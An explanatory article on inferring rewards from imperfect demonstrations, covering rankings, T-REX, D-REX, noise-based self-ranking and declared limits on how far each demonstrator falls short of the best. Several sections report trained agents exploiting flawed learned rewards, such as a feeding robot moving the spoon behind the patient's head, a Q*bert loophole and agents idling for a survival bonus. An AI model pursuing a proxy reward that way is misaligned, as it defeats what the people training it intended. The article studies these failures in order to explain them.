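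Since β and r appear only as a product, reversing the sign of both changes none of the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues allow each type of evidence its own β, so let β_D describe the courier's driving and β_C the courier's ranking. Reversing the signs of β_D, β_C and r together still leaves every probability the same, so adding a ranking doesn't by itself determine the sign of r.

The ranking becomes useful once the observer assumes that β_C is positive. It then also shows the sign of β_D, which no record of the courier's driving could do. The courier takes A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on the rest. If the courier ranks A above B, then β_D is positive. If the courier ranks B above A, then β_D is negative, and the courier usually takes the worse route.

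It is easier to believe that people judge well than that they perform well. The courier has to know the roads, make a plan and carry it out to drive well, but only has to recognise the better of two finished mornings to compare them. A comparison also makes clear which options the person considered. Jeon and colleagues point out that the options behind a demonstration are implicit, so the observer may get them wrong, as happens when the courier has never heard of C.

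The assumption can still fail, and more comparisons will not help if the ranker makes the same mistake every time. A courier who mainly remembers how each morning ended might consistently rank a slow drive with a pleasant last mile above a fast one. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward than one a designer could write by hand. If the courier's employer does the ranking instead, the observer learns the employer's reward, and the courier may be suboptimal only by the employer's standards.

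### With unlimited comparisons

Skalse and colleagues work out what the observer still cannot determine after unlimited comparisons from a reliable ranker. The answer depends on whether the ranker compares only whole trajectories or also fragments of them, and on whether the ranker makes mistakes according to a Boltzmann model with a known positive β.

| What the ranker compares | Mistakes | What remains undetermined |
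|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Boltzmann | Nothing |
| Whole trajectories | Boltzmann | Potential shaping |
| Fragments of any length | None | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
| Whole trajectories | None | At least the scale and potential shaping |
| Gambles between whole trajectories | None | The scale and potential shaping |

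The table omits the rewards for impossible moves, which no comparison can reveal. When the ranker compares only whole trajectories or gambles between them, the rewards for moves unreachable from any starting state are also undetermined. Shaping is undetectable only if every starting state has the same potential, because it changes each trajectory's return by an amount that depends on where the trajectory starts.

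The first row is possible because a fragment can be a single move, and the ranker can compare it with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If β is 1 and the ranker chooses the move over the empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, the move's reward is 1.

We can infer the size of the differences in reward from a ranker's Boltzmann mistakes, as we can from those in the courier's own choices. A perfect ranker puts A above B every time, whether the rewards for A, B and C are (10, 9, 0) or (10, 1, 0). A Boltzmann ranker with β equal to 1 puts A above B about 73 per cent of the time when the rewards are (10, 9, 0) and 99.99 per cent of the time when they are (10, 1, 0).

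Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. Suppose the ranker instead picks the wrong option one time in ten, however different the options are. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann model would infer a difference of 2.2 between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. But the difference between A and C should be the sum of the other two, 4.4. The observer could tell from this contradiction that the model was wrong, but could not do so with only two routes.

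If the rankings contain no mistakes, comparing single deliveries cannot separate the reward (10, 9, 0) from (10, 1, 0), but comparing longer tasks can. If the courier makes two deliveries a day and γ is 0.9, taking A and then C is worth 10 under both rewards, while taking B twice is worth 17.1 under the first and 1.9 under the second. Ranking these two days therefore shows which of the two rewards is correct.

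Rankings and behaviour can also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources of data can each rule out something the other cannot, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. In the bridge example, a Boltzmann-rational courier's routes depend only on each route's average reward, so they show whether A or B is better on average but not how much the state of the bridge matters. Ranking the mornings shows that an open bridge is better than a closed one.

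In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a robot chose which type of evidence to request. Demonstrations were best while the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate.

### A guarantee that nobody can check

With a limited ranking, the learned reward will contain errors. Theorem 1 in Brown and colleagues' paper on automatically ranked demonstrations is the condition, already applied to the courier's single choice, for beating the demonstrator's average despite such errors. Its general form is

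J(π* | R*) − J(D | R*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Here R* is the true reward, π* is the best policy under it, and J(D | R*) is the average return of the recorded demonstrations, so the left-hand side is the optimality gap. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. The error ε(s) is the true reward in state s minus the learned one, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute error in any state. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature count between the learned policy and π*.

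The proof splits the learned policy's shortfall from π* into two parts. The first is w · (Φ_π* − Φ_π̂), where Φ_π* and Φ_π̂ are the feature counts of the best and learned policies. The limit on the weights keeps this to at most ε_Φ. The second part comes from the errors, which add up over a trajectory to at most ‖ε‖∞(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ). This bound is doubled because the errors may make π* look worse than it is and the learned policy look better. If the total shortfall is smaller than the demonstrator's, the learned policy outperforms the demonstrator.

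If γ is 0.9 and no error exceeds 0.01, the last term is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, so the demonstrator's gap must be larger than 0.2 plus ε_Φ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so 0.2 is 2 per cent of the maximum. Errors of up to 0.25 would raise the last term to 5, and the theorem would then apply only to very poor demonstrators.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose two features have weights of 0.5 each, the best policy collects one unit of one feature at every step, and the learned policy collects one unit of the other. Both policies have a return of 5, so the learned policy is also optimal. But their feature counts differ by 10, so no demonstrator could be bad enough to meet the condition.

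The theorem's condition is easier to meet if the learned policy is optimal for the learned reward. Under that reward, π* can do no better than the learned policy, so w · (Φ_π* − Φ_π̂) is zero or negative and one can drop ε_Φ. In the example with errors of up to 0.01, a gap above 0.2 would be enough.

Ranking the demonstrations doesn't let an observer check the condition, since the true reward is still unknown. The theorem doesn't refer to rankings, which help only by making the learned reward more accurate. It depends on the learned reward's largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached. Experiments have to test whether the learned reward is accurate enough in those unvisited states.

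### T-REX on robots and Atari games

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX, their method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations. They started with three simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. To produce demonstrations of varying quality, they trained an agent on the true reward and saved its policy at regular intervals. They kept only the worst demonstrations, ranked them by true return, and gave T-REX the ranking but not the returns. The table shows how far each policy travelled. It includes GAIL, one of two imitation methods they compared with T-REX. The other, behavioural cloning from observation, fell short of the best demonstration in every case.

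| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
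| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, but it often remained far from the optimum. The robot crawled in the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations. The T-REX policy crawled faster, but it covered less than a quarter of the distance that a policy trained on the true reward did. Brown and colleagues also combined the learned reward with a penalty for using large forces. This penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the ranking was still necessary.

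The T-REX experiments used 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. In a repeat of the test with human rankings, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of demonstrations and picked the better one. Each pair received six judgements, and T-REX used the majority view, leaving out pairs without a clear majority.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
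|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with human rankings. These results come from the best of three training runs for each game, so a typical run may do worse.

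The learned reward did not always match the true one, even when the policy scored well. In Pong, it rewarded long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, it was a poor predictor of scores for better play, yet the policy learned a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The result was more encouraging in Space Invaders, where the network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstrator had cleared the screen.

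The human rankings also test the assumption that people judge better than they perform. In Enduro, the workers' majority choices were right only 59 per cent of the time, not far above chance, and T-REX scored almost nothing. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, since T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 63 per cent accuracy and failed in Pong with 80 per cent.

Brown and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Hopper, repeatedly swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the true ranking. T-REX still worked with up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality, so the result may overstate how well the method would work with more serious misjudgements.

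Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on human novices' demonstrations, which they ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the average novice in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Brown and colleagues note that these two games, like Hero, require the player to find a way through a maze and balance several objectives.

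### Accurate rewards, bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies cases in which a learned reward orders new pairs of trajectories correctly but produces a bad policy. Daniel Brown co-wrote the paper, which uses essentially the same training objective as T-REX. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Each reward network learned from 52,326 error-free comparisons and could observe everything the true reward depended on.

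| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher return under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so these failures did not come from poor optimization of the learned reward. In the feeding task, the two returns were 277 and 124, respectively.

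The feeding robot failed because nearly all the trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. Both distances give the same ordering in front of the face, but under the signed distance, moving the spoon behind the patient's head earns more reward than feeding the patient. In the reaching task, good trajectories tended to be slightly faster, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

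This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on correlations in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when this happens during reward learning. A better-known example of causal confusion comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that such agents receive the true reward throughout training, so even a perfect learned reward would not prevent this kind of failure.

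The courier's ranking can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose the courier cares only about time, but on the ranked routes every ten minutes saved comes with ten kilometres of motorway. If we measure time saved in units of ten minutes and motorway distance in units of ten kilometres, A has features (2, 2) and B has (1, 1). Ranking A above B shows only that the two weights have a positive sum. If training starts both weights at zero, it increases them equally, because they have the same effect on the loss. Now add a ring road that saves no time but has 50 kilometres of motorway, giving it features (0, 5). With both weights at 0.5, the ring road is worth 2.5 and A is worth 2, so the machine takes the ring road. The learned reward orders A and B correctly, and further comparisons of routes with the same correlation would not correct the weights.

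Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs and mistakes in the comparisons made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. When the simulated ranker made Boltzmann mistakes, the learned reward did at least as well on test pairs as one learned from perfect comparisons, but the resulting policy was far worse. Some rewards that ordered 99.5 per cent of validation pairs correctly produced worse policies than others that ordered 98.5 per cent correctly.

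Hiding part of what the ranker cares about also hurt performance. When the feeding robot's network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited information succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the robot needed the missing information to learn the reward but not to do the task.

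Perhaps T-REX did so much better with HalfCheetah and Hopper partly because those robots could hardly overshoot. If the better demonstrations move forward faster, moving even faster is better still. But feeding has a target, so going further in the direction that distinguished the better trajectories eventually makes things worse. Ranked demonstrations that all stop short of the target don't determine where it is.

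Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse this mismatch mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low average error on test data guarantees low worst-case regret, but that a low error can still be too high to give this guarantee. They find that the main cause is that the policy visits different states once it starts to maximize the learned reward.

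The average error may have to be very low to keep the error small in every state. For example, if every state makes up at least one ten-thousandth of the data, an average error below one millionth ensures that no state's error exceeds 0.01, the figure in the example for Theorem 1. If some states never appear in the data, even an average error of zero can't ensure this.

Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising the policy for leaving familiar states, and performance became even worse. They suspect that another form of penalty could still work. They also suggest that collecting more comparisons during learning may ease some of the problems. The ranker could then compare the spoon behind the patient's head with an ordinary attempt at feeding, a comparison missing from the original data. Even this may not help if the network cannot observe what the ranker cares about, which Tien and colleagues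 regard as an open problem.

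## What can replace a ranking when nobody supplies one?

Many collections of demonstrations come without a ranking, and the demonstrators may no longer be available to provide one. Anyone who wants to do better than the demonstrators then needs other information about quality. One way to get it is to produce runs that are almost certainly worse than the demonstrations.

### Adding noise on purpose

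"Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations" (Brown et al., 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which generates its own ranking. D-REX first uses behavioural cloning to train a policy that imitates the demonstrator. It then runs this policy many times, replacing a proportion η of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with lower η above runs with higher η. Finally, it learns a reward from this ranking, as T-REX does.

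A copy of the courier takes A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on 40 per cent. With noise η, its expected return is

(1 − η)(0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B) + η(r_A + r_B + r_C) / 3

This falls as η rises if and only if 4r_A + r_B > 5r_C. Every pair of noise levels gives the same inequality, so the artificial ranking amounts to assuming that the courier does better than someone picking routes at random.

That assumption excludes both the zero reward and the reversed reward. Under the zero reward, or any other constant reward, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If a reward R satisfies the inequality, −R reverses it. This holds in any task, because a demonstrator who does strictly better than random under R does strictly worse under −R. D-REX needs no human preferences or scores, but it needs this normative assumption to fix the reward's sign, which no number of demonstrations can determine.

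Assuming that the courier is better than random excludes two of the five rewards that fitted its behaviour, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), but allows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The courier is already optimal under (1, 1, 0), so the assumption doesn't show that a better policy exists, or which of A and B is better. D-REX would choose A. If it compares the noise levels by their average returns and starts with equal rewards, training changes r_A, r_B and r_C in the proportions 4, 1 and −5. A gains most because the courier takes it most often, so here D-REX treats the more frequent choice as better, as a Boltzmann model with a positive β does.

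D-REX's assumption that the demonstrator does better than random, which Brown and colleagues call weak, fails for a demonstrator who overlooks a good option. If the rewards are (10, 5, 20), the courier averages 8, while a random choice averages 11.7. This courier does worse than random whenever C is the best route, and D-REX would then learn to avoid C.

### Correcting a repeated mistake

D-REX is more useful when the reward depends on features that many choices share. Suppose again that the courier's route has 50 junctions, each with a wrong turn that adds a minute, and that the courier takes the wrong turn at one junction in ten. A copy with noise η takes 5 + 20η wrong turns on average, which rises from 5 to 25 as η goes from 0 to 1. If the learned reward depends only on driving time, it will penalise extra minutes, and the best policy under it will make no wrong turns.

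D-REX can even correct a mistake that the courier makes every day. Suppose the courier always misreads one sign and slips at one in ten of the other 49 junctions. The trips take 5.9 extra minutes on average without noise and 25 with complete noise, so the learned reward still penalizes extra minutes, and the resulting policy takes the correct turn everywhere. Copying the courier's most common action at each junction would keep the misreading. D-REX would keep it too if the learned reward had a separate weight for each junction, because the wrong turn at that sign is more common in the runs with less noise.

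Even when a policy is better than random, adding more noise doesn't necessarily make it worse. A driver who makes a few random movements may go off the edge of a mountain road, while one who moves entirely at random may never leave the depot and so avoid the crash.

Brown and colleagues prove that noise increases the expected number of wrong actions, assuming that each state has one optimal action, the states visited are independent of each other, and the copy picks the optimal action with the same probability q in every state. If there are many possible actions, the expected number of wrong ones in T steps is T(1 − q(1 − η)), where η is the noise level. With T = 1,000 and q = 0.6, this is 400 without noise, 700 with η at one half and 1,000 with complete noise. The proof counts wrong actions without considering how bad each one is, which is the problem on the mountain road. In tests on two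 simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

### What D-REX achieved

The table compares D-REX with the best demonstration and with the imitation method GAIL. The last column shows the Atari results with a reward of one point for every step survived instead of the learned reward.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | One point per step |
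|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 2,700.2 | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 85.2 | Not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 364.8 | 624 |

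D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In Pong, it scored below even the average demonstration, which scored 3.7. Its Q\*bert score came from a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so they may overstate how well the method usually performs.

Agents trained on the survival bonus also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so D-REX's success in those games is weak evidence that it learned what the demonstrator was trying to do. Its success in Enduro and Seaquest is stronger evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and agents trained on the bonus scored close to zero.

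These tests were also somewhat favourable to the noise assumption. The demonstrators were partly trained agents that Brown and colleagues chose because they played well above random and well below the best achievable level. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also in effect supplied a small ranking by hand, adding four runs in which the player did nothing and placing them below all the others. Without these runs, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the added runs bring in some knowledge of the task.

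### How much worse is a noisier run?

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) shows that, as a result, the training loss for three runs at different noise levels is lowest when the middle run's learned return is exactly halfway between the other two. This holds whether the levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent, although a policy with 1 per cent noise should perform almost as well as one with none.

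Adding noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks lowered their performance along an S-shaped curve. The curve fitted the decline with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX implies. Its height, position and steepness differed between tasks.

An observer who doesn't know the true reward can't measure this curve directly. Chen and colleagues estimate it with adversarial IRL, a method that learns a reward and a policy together by training the reward to score demonstrations above the policy's own runs. They add noise to the policy, score the noisy runs with this first reward, and fit an S-shaped curve to the scores. They then train a second reward so that each run's return matches the curve. To make the first reward more reliable, they also include noisy runs in its training.

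| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | Refined method's policy | D-REX reward: correlation with true reward | Refined reward: correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.970 |

Only part of this improvement came from the curve. When D-REX was trained on the refined method's noisy runs instead of its own, its correlation for Hopper rose to 0.880, so most of that gain came from better runs. For Ant, the same change lowered D-REX's correlation to 0.199, while the refined method reached 0.970 with the same runs.

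The policy results also depend on information that an observer wouldn't have, because Chen and colleagues learned five rewards with each method and trained a policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A test on a real robot avoided this problem, since there was no true reward. The robot learned a table tennis stroke from five imperfect demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrator's, and it succeeded on 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for adversarial IRL.

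The refinement assumes that performance follows an S-shaped curve and that the first reward is roughly right, rather than relying only on the order of noise levels. If the first reward omits something the demonstrator cares about, the curve will too.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identified two problems with using noise. Its effect depends on its timing, since random actions do little harm while a robot is idle. It also can't produce behaviour worse than random, such as a HalfCheetah robot that runs backwards when it should run forwards. To degrade the copies without noise, they tried giving them fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a penalty that pushes network weights towards zero.

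The results were preliminary and mixed. For HalfCheetah, the weight penalty produced a policy that scored 8,022, against 2,853 for the noise-based method. For Ant, all three alternatives scored below 1,000, while the best demonstration scored 1,559 and the noise-based method 3,944. Copies trained with a penalty of 1 or 100 performed well, but one trained with a penalty of 10 acted at random. Ranking those copies by penalty size would therefore have put some in the wrong order.

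### Declaring how bad each demonstrator can be

A learner can infer little from noise when demonstrators are good at different things. In a May 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues instead have the observer specify a limit ε on each demonstrator's optimality gap. The observer doesn't need to compare demonstrators or model how they choose.

Let d be a policy's occupancy measure, scaled so that its return is r · d. If demonstrator k has occupancy measure d_k and limit ε_k, the declaration means that

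r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every policy d

Each of these inequalities is linear in the reward. There are too many policies to check one by one, so Kim and colleagues introduce a number v(s) for each state, which must be at least r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action a. The inequalities for demonstrator k then reduce to a single one:

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

For the courier, v is a single number at least as large as r_A, r_B and r_C, and v − (0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B) is at most ε. The rewards that satisfy one demonstrator's constraints form a region with flat sides, and the feasible reward set for several demonstrators is the intersection of their regions. As before, rewards are non-negative and add up to one.

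Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this intersection, and Theorem 3.5 gives a condition under which the intersection must shrink. Suppose a second courier always takes C, with a declared limit of 0.3. The reward (0.5, 0.5, 0) was feasible with only the first courier, because it makes both of that courier's routes equally good. But under this reward the second courier falls 0.5 short of the best route, more than the declared 0.3, so the reward is no longer feasible.

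If earlier demonstrators used n state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, a limit below α/n is enough to shrink the set. In a large task, n may be in the thousands, so that limit would be tiny. A larger limit may also work, because the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's gap exceeds its limit under at least one reward still in the set.

### How close does the intersection get?

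A smaller set of rewards is useful only if those rewards lead to good policies. To measure this, Kim and colleagues compare the truly optimal policy's return with the best possible return under each remaining reward, and take the largest shortfall. They assume the declared limits don't exclude the rewards the observer wants to recover.

By Theorem 3.6, this worst-case shortfall is at most the distance between some demonstrator's occupancy measure and the optimal one, plus that demonstrator's limit. The observer can also use a mixture of demonstrators. Suppose route A is truly best, and a courier with a limit of 0.05 takes it on 95 per cent of mornings and B on the rest. The courier's occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by 0.05 on each route, or 0.1 in total, so the bound is 0.15. The actual worst-case shortfall is about 0.053. The bound is useful only if some demonstrator or mixture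 is close to optimal and has a small declared limit.

Theorem 3.7 is meant for cases where no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose that under some wrong reward, another policy beats the truly optimal one by more than δ, and the truly optimal policy still beats demonstrator k by at least ε_k − δ. Adding the two margins puts demonstrator k more than ε_k below the other policy, which contradicts its declared bound and rules out the wrong reward. The theorem's condition guarantees such a demonstrator for every reward that is wrong by more than δ, so the worst-case shortfall is at most δ.

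This condition is very hard to meet. Suppose A is truly best and consider the reward (0, 1, 0). Always taking A gets zero reward, so it cannot beat any demonstrator, and the theorem's condition fails for every δ below 1. The same problem arises in larger environments with a reward that is positive for an action the optimal policy never takes and zero elsewhere. The theorem is correct, but it gives a useful guarantee only if no policy can take such actions much of the time.

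A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that the difficulty goes beyond this theorem. Suppose every declared limit is at least 0.1, and consider the reward (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). No route is more than 0.1 worse than the best, so every courier stays within their limit, however badly they drive. But B is best under this reward, and always taking A falls 0.1 short. Adding more couriers therefore can't reduce the worst-case shortfall below the smallest declared limit. In larger environments, mixing a wrong reward with enough of the constant reward has the same effect, because it shrinks the differences between policies until they fit within the limits.

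### When other estimators fail

In Proposition 3.9, Kim and colleagues compare their approach with maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators. For each estimator, they construct demonstrations from which it learns a badly wrong reward, even though the bound in Theorem 3.6 can be made arbitrarily small.

The maximum-entropy example has one good demonstrator and many bad ones. Suppose one courier takes A on 90 per cent of mornings and B on the rest, while two others always take B. If the estimator uses the same β for all three, it assigns B the higher reward, because B makes up 70 per cent of the choices. Giving the bad couriers a smaller β only increases the number of them needed to produce this result. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the bad couriers have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, so adding more of them has no effect. But an observer who knew these limits could simply copy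 the good courier.

In the ranking example, a good courier always takes A, two middling couriers take B nearly every morning and A on the rest, and a bad courier always takes C. The estimator learns from three comparisons, each ranking one of the other couriers above the bad one. In two of the three, the higher-ranked courier mostly takes B, and the estimator puts the entire reward on B.

This problem is less serious for ranking than it appears, because the example omits the comparisons between the good courier and the middling ones. If we add both comparisons, and the middling couriers take A on 1 per cent of mornings, the same estimator assigns all the reward to A. The example shows that a few correct comparisons can mislead a learner, but a full ranking of these four couriers would not have misled it.

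Kim and colleagues argue that demonstrators who are equally good overall but have different skills can't be strictly ranked. An observer can still declare a limit for each demonstrator.

### Why a constant reward survives

No declaration of this kind excludes the constant reward, under which every demonstrator's gap is zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, and select the feasible reward that maximises

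r · (average demonstrator's occupancy − baseline's occupancy)

The constant reward scores zero on this measure, so the method won't select it if the demonstrators outperform the baseline under at least one feasible reward.

For the courier, a baseline that picks routes at random gives an objective of (4r_A + r_B − 5r_C) / 15. This is the same combination of rewards as in D-REX's inequality, so both methods favour A over B for the same reason. The limit determines the size of that preference. With a limit of 0.2, the chosen reward is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and with a limit of 0.4 it is (1, 0, 0). In both cases, the courier's gap under the chosen reward equals the limit, so the method's apparent estimate of how much the courier could improve is the number that the observer put in.

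Kim and colleagues describe two other ways to narrow the set. An observer who knows that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin can add this as a linear constraint, which excludes the constant reward if the margin is positive. The observer can also require that any action no demonstrator took look worse than the alternatives. This would count against C, which would be a mistake if the couriers had never heard of it.

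### Shortcuts and arithmetic

In the grid world where each demonstrator knew one of 20 shortcuts, Kim and colleagues' method learned a reward from all 20 demonstrators. Under that reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the highest-scoring policy by 0.043, compared with 0.550 under the reward learned by maximum entropy. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. As demonstrators were added, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with Kim and colleagues' method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

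Every demonstrator in these tests had a declared limit of 0.1. The limits alone can't guarantee a worst-case shortfall below 0.1, so the final figures of 0.043 and 0.002 must be partly due to the choice of reward within the feasible set, and therefore to the baseline.

The baseline mattered even more in the language-model test, where each of five demonstrators could use only one arithmetic tool. The demonstrators wrote a placeholder for every tool they didn't know, and the baseline wrote it for every tool, so they differed only in the demonstrators' correct tool calls. That difference is a very strong hint about what to reward. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to one with a single wrong tool in 70.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32.3 per cent for maximum entropy. Its success rate rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five.

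### Where the limit comes from

The method needs a limit for each demonstrator, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints.

Both checks have weaknesses. Measuring performance requires independent information about which behaviour is good, which the observer lacks. The constraints can't show that a limit is too strict, because the constant reward satisfies even a limit of zero. If the courier's true reward is (1, 0, 0), the gap is 0.4, so a declared limit of 0.2 wrongly excludes it. The feasible set would still contain many other rewards, and nothing in the courier's record would show that the true one was missing.

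The limits are therefore normative assumptions, just as a ranking is. They may be easier to provide than a ranking in some settings, such as when an employer knows from delivery times that no courier loses more than ten minutes a day. But the employer must already know that time is what matters.

### Other information about quality

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* uses similar limits but adds a demonstrator whom the observer knows to be optimal. As in the earlier expert and novice example, the novice's limit then restricts how bad the novice's route can be. The limit gives no information about a route that neither of them takes, and a novice who behaves exactly like the expert adds no information beyond what the expert provides. An observer who knows who the expert is can also get an optimal policy by copying the expert.

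Labelled failures can also substitute for a ranking. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) give the learner both successful and failed demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that failures can reduce ambiguity about the reward. The labels act as a ranking with two levels, so they can exclude the constant and reversed rewards. This assumes that the labeller judged the demonstrations by the reward the learner is trying to recover. If a courier's employer labels late deliveries as failures, the labels will not reflect the courier's own dislike of steep hills.

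An observer may instead know which features are good and which are bad, as in Syed and Schapire's 2008 method. Suppose driving time and tolls are both bad, but nobody knows which matters more. Always taking A, which takes 20 minutes and has no toll, must then be better than what a courier does who pays no tolls but averages 24 minutes. A ten-minute tunnel with a toll might be better or worse. Brown and colleagues point out that this approach requires someone to design the features by hand and know their true signs.

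The dates of demonstrations can also replace a ranking if the demonstrator is still learning. Suppose a new courier takes routes A and B equally often in January, but takes A on 60 per cent of mornings in June. If the courier has improved, the change in average reward, 0.1(r_A − r_B), is positive, so A is better. This assumes that practice caused the change, but roadworks on B or the courier becoming bored and careless could also have caused it.

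*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) is one of several papers that estimate each demonstrator's reliability along with a shared reward, so that more reliable demonstrators have more influence. A simple version gives each courier a separate β that can't be negative. Suppose one courier takes A on 90 of 100 mornings, and another takes B on 60 of 100. The model can treat the first as skilled and the second as random, or the reverse, but the first explanation fits the data far better. The model therefore identifies the more consistent courier as the expert. It would do the same if that courier were consistently wrong, because it doesn't allow a negative β.

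Focused satisficing, an approach presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, assumes that people often stop at a result that is good enough for them. If the courier considers every recorded morning acceptable, a learner can aim for mornings the courier would also accept. But under a constant reward, every possible morning is equally acceptable, so acceptability alone doesn't show that any policy would be better than the courier's.
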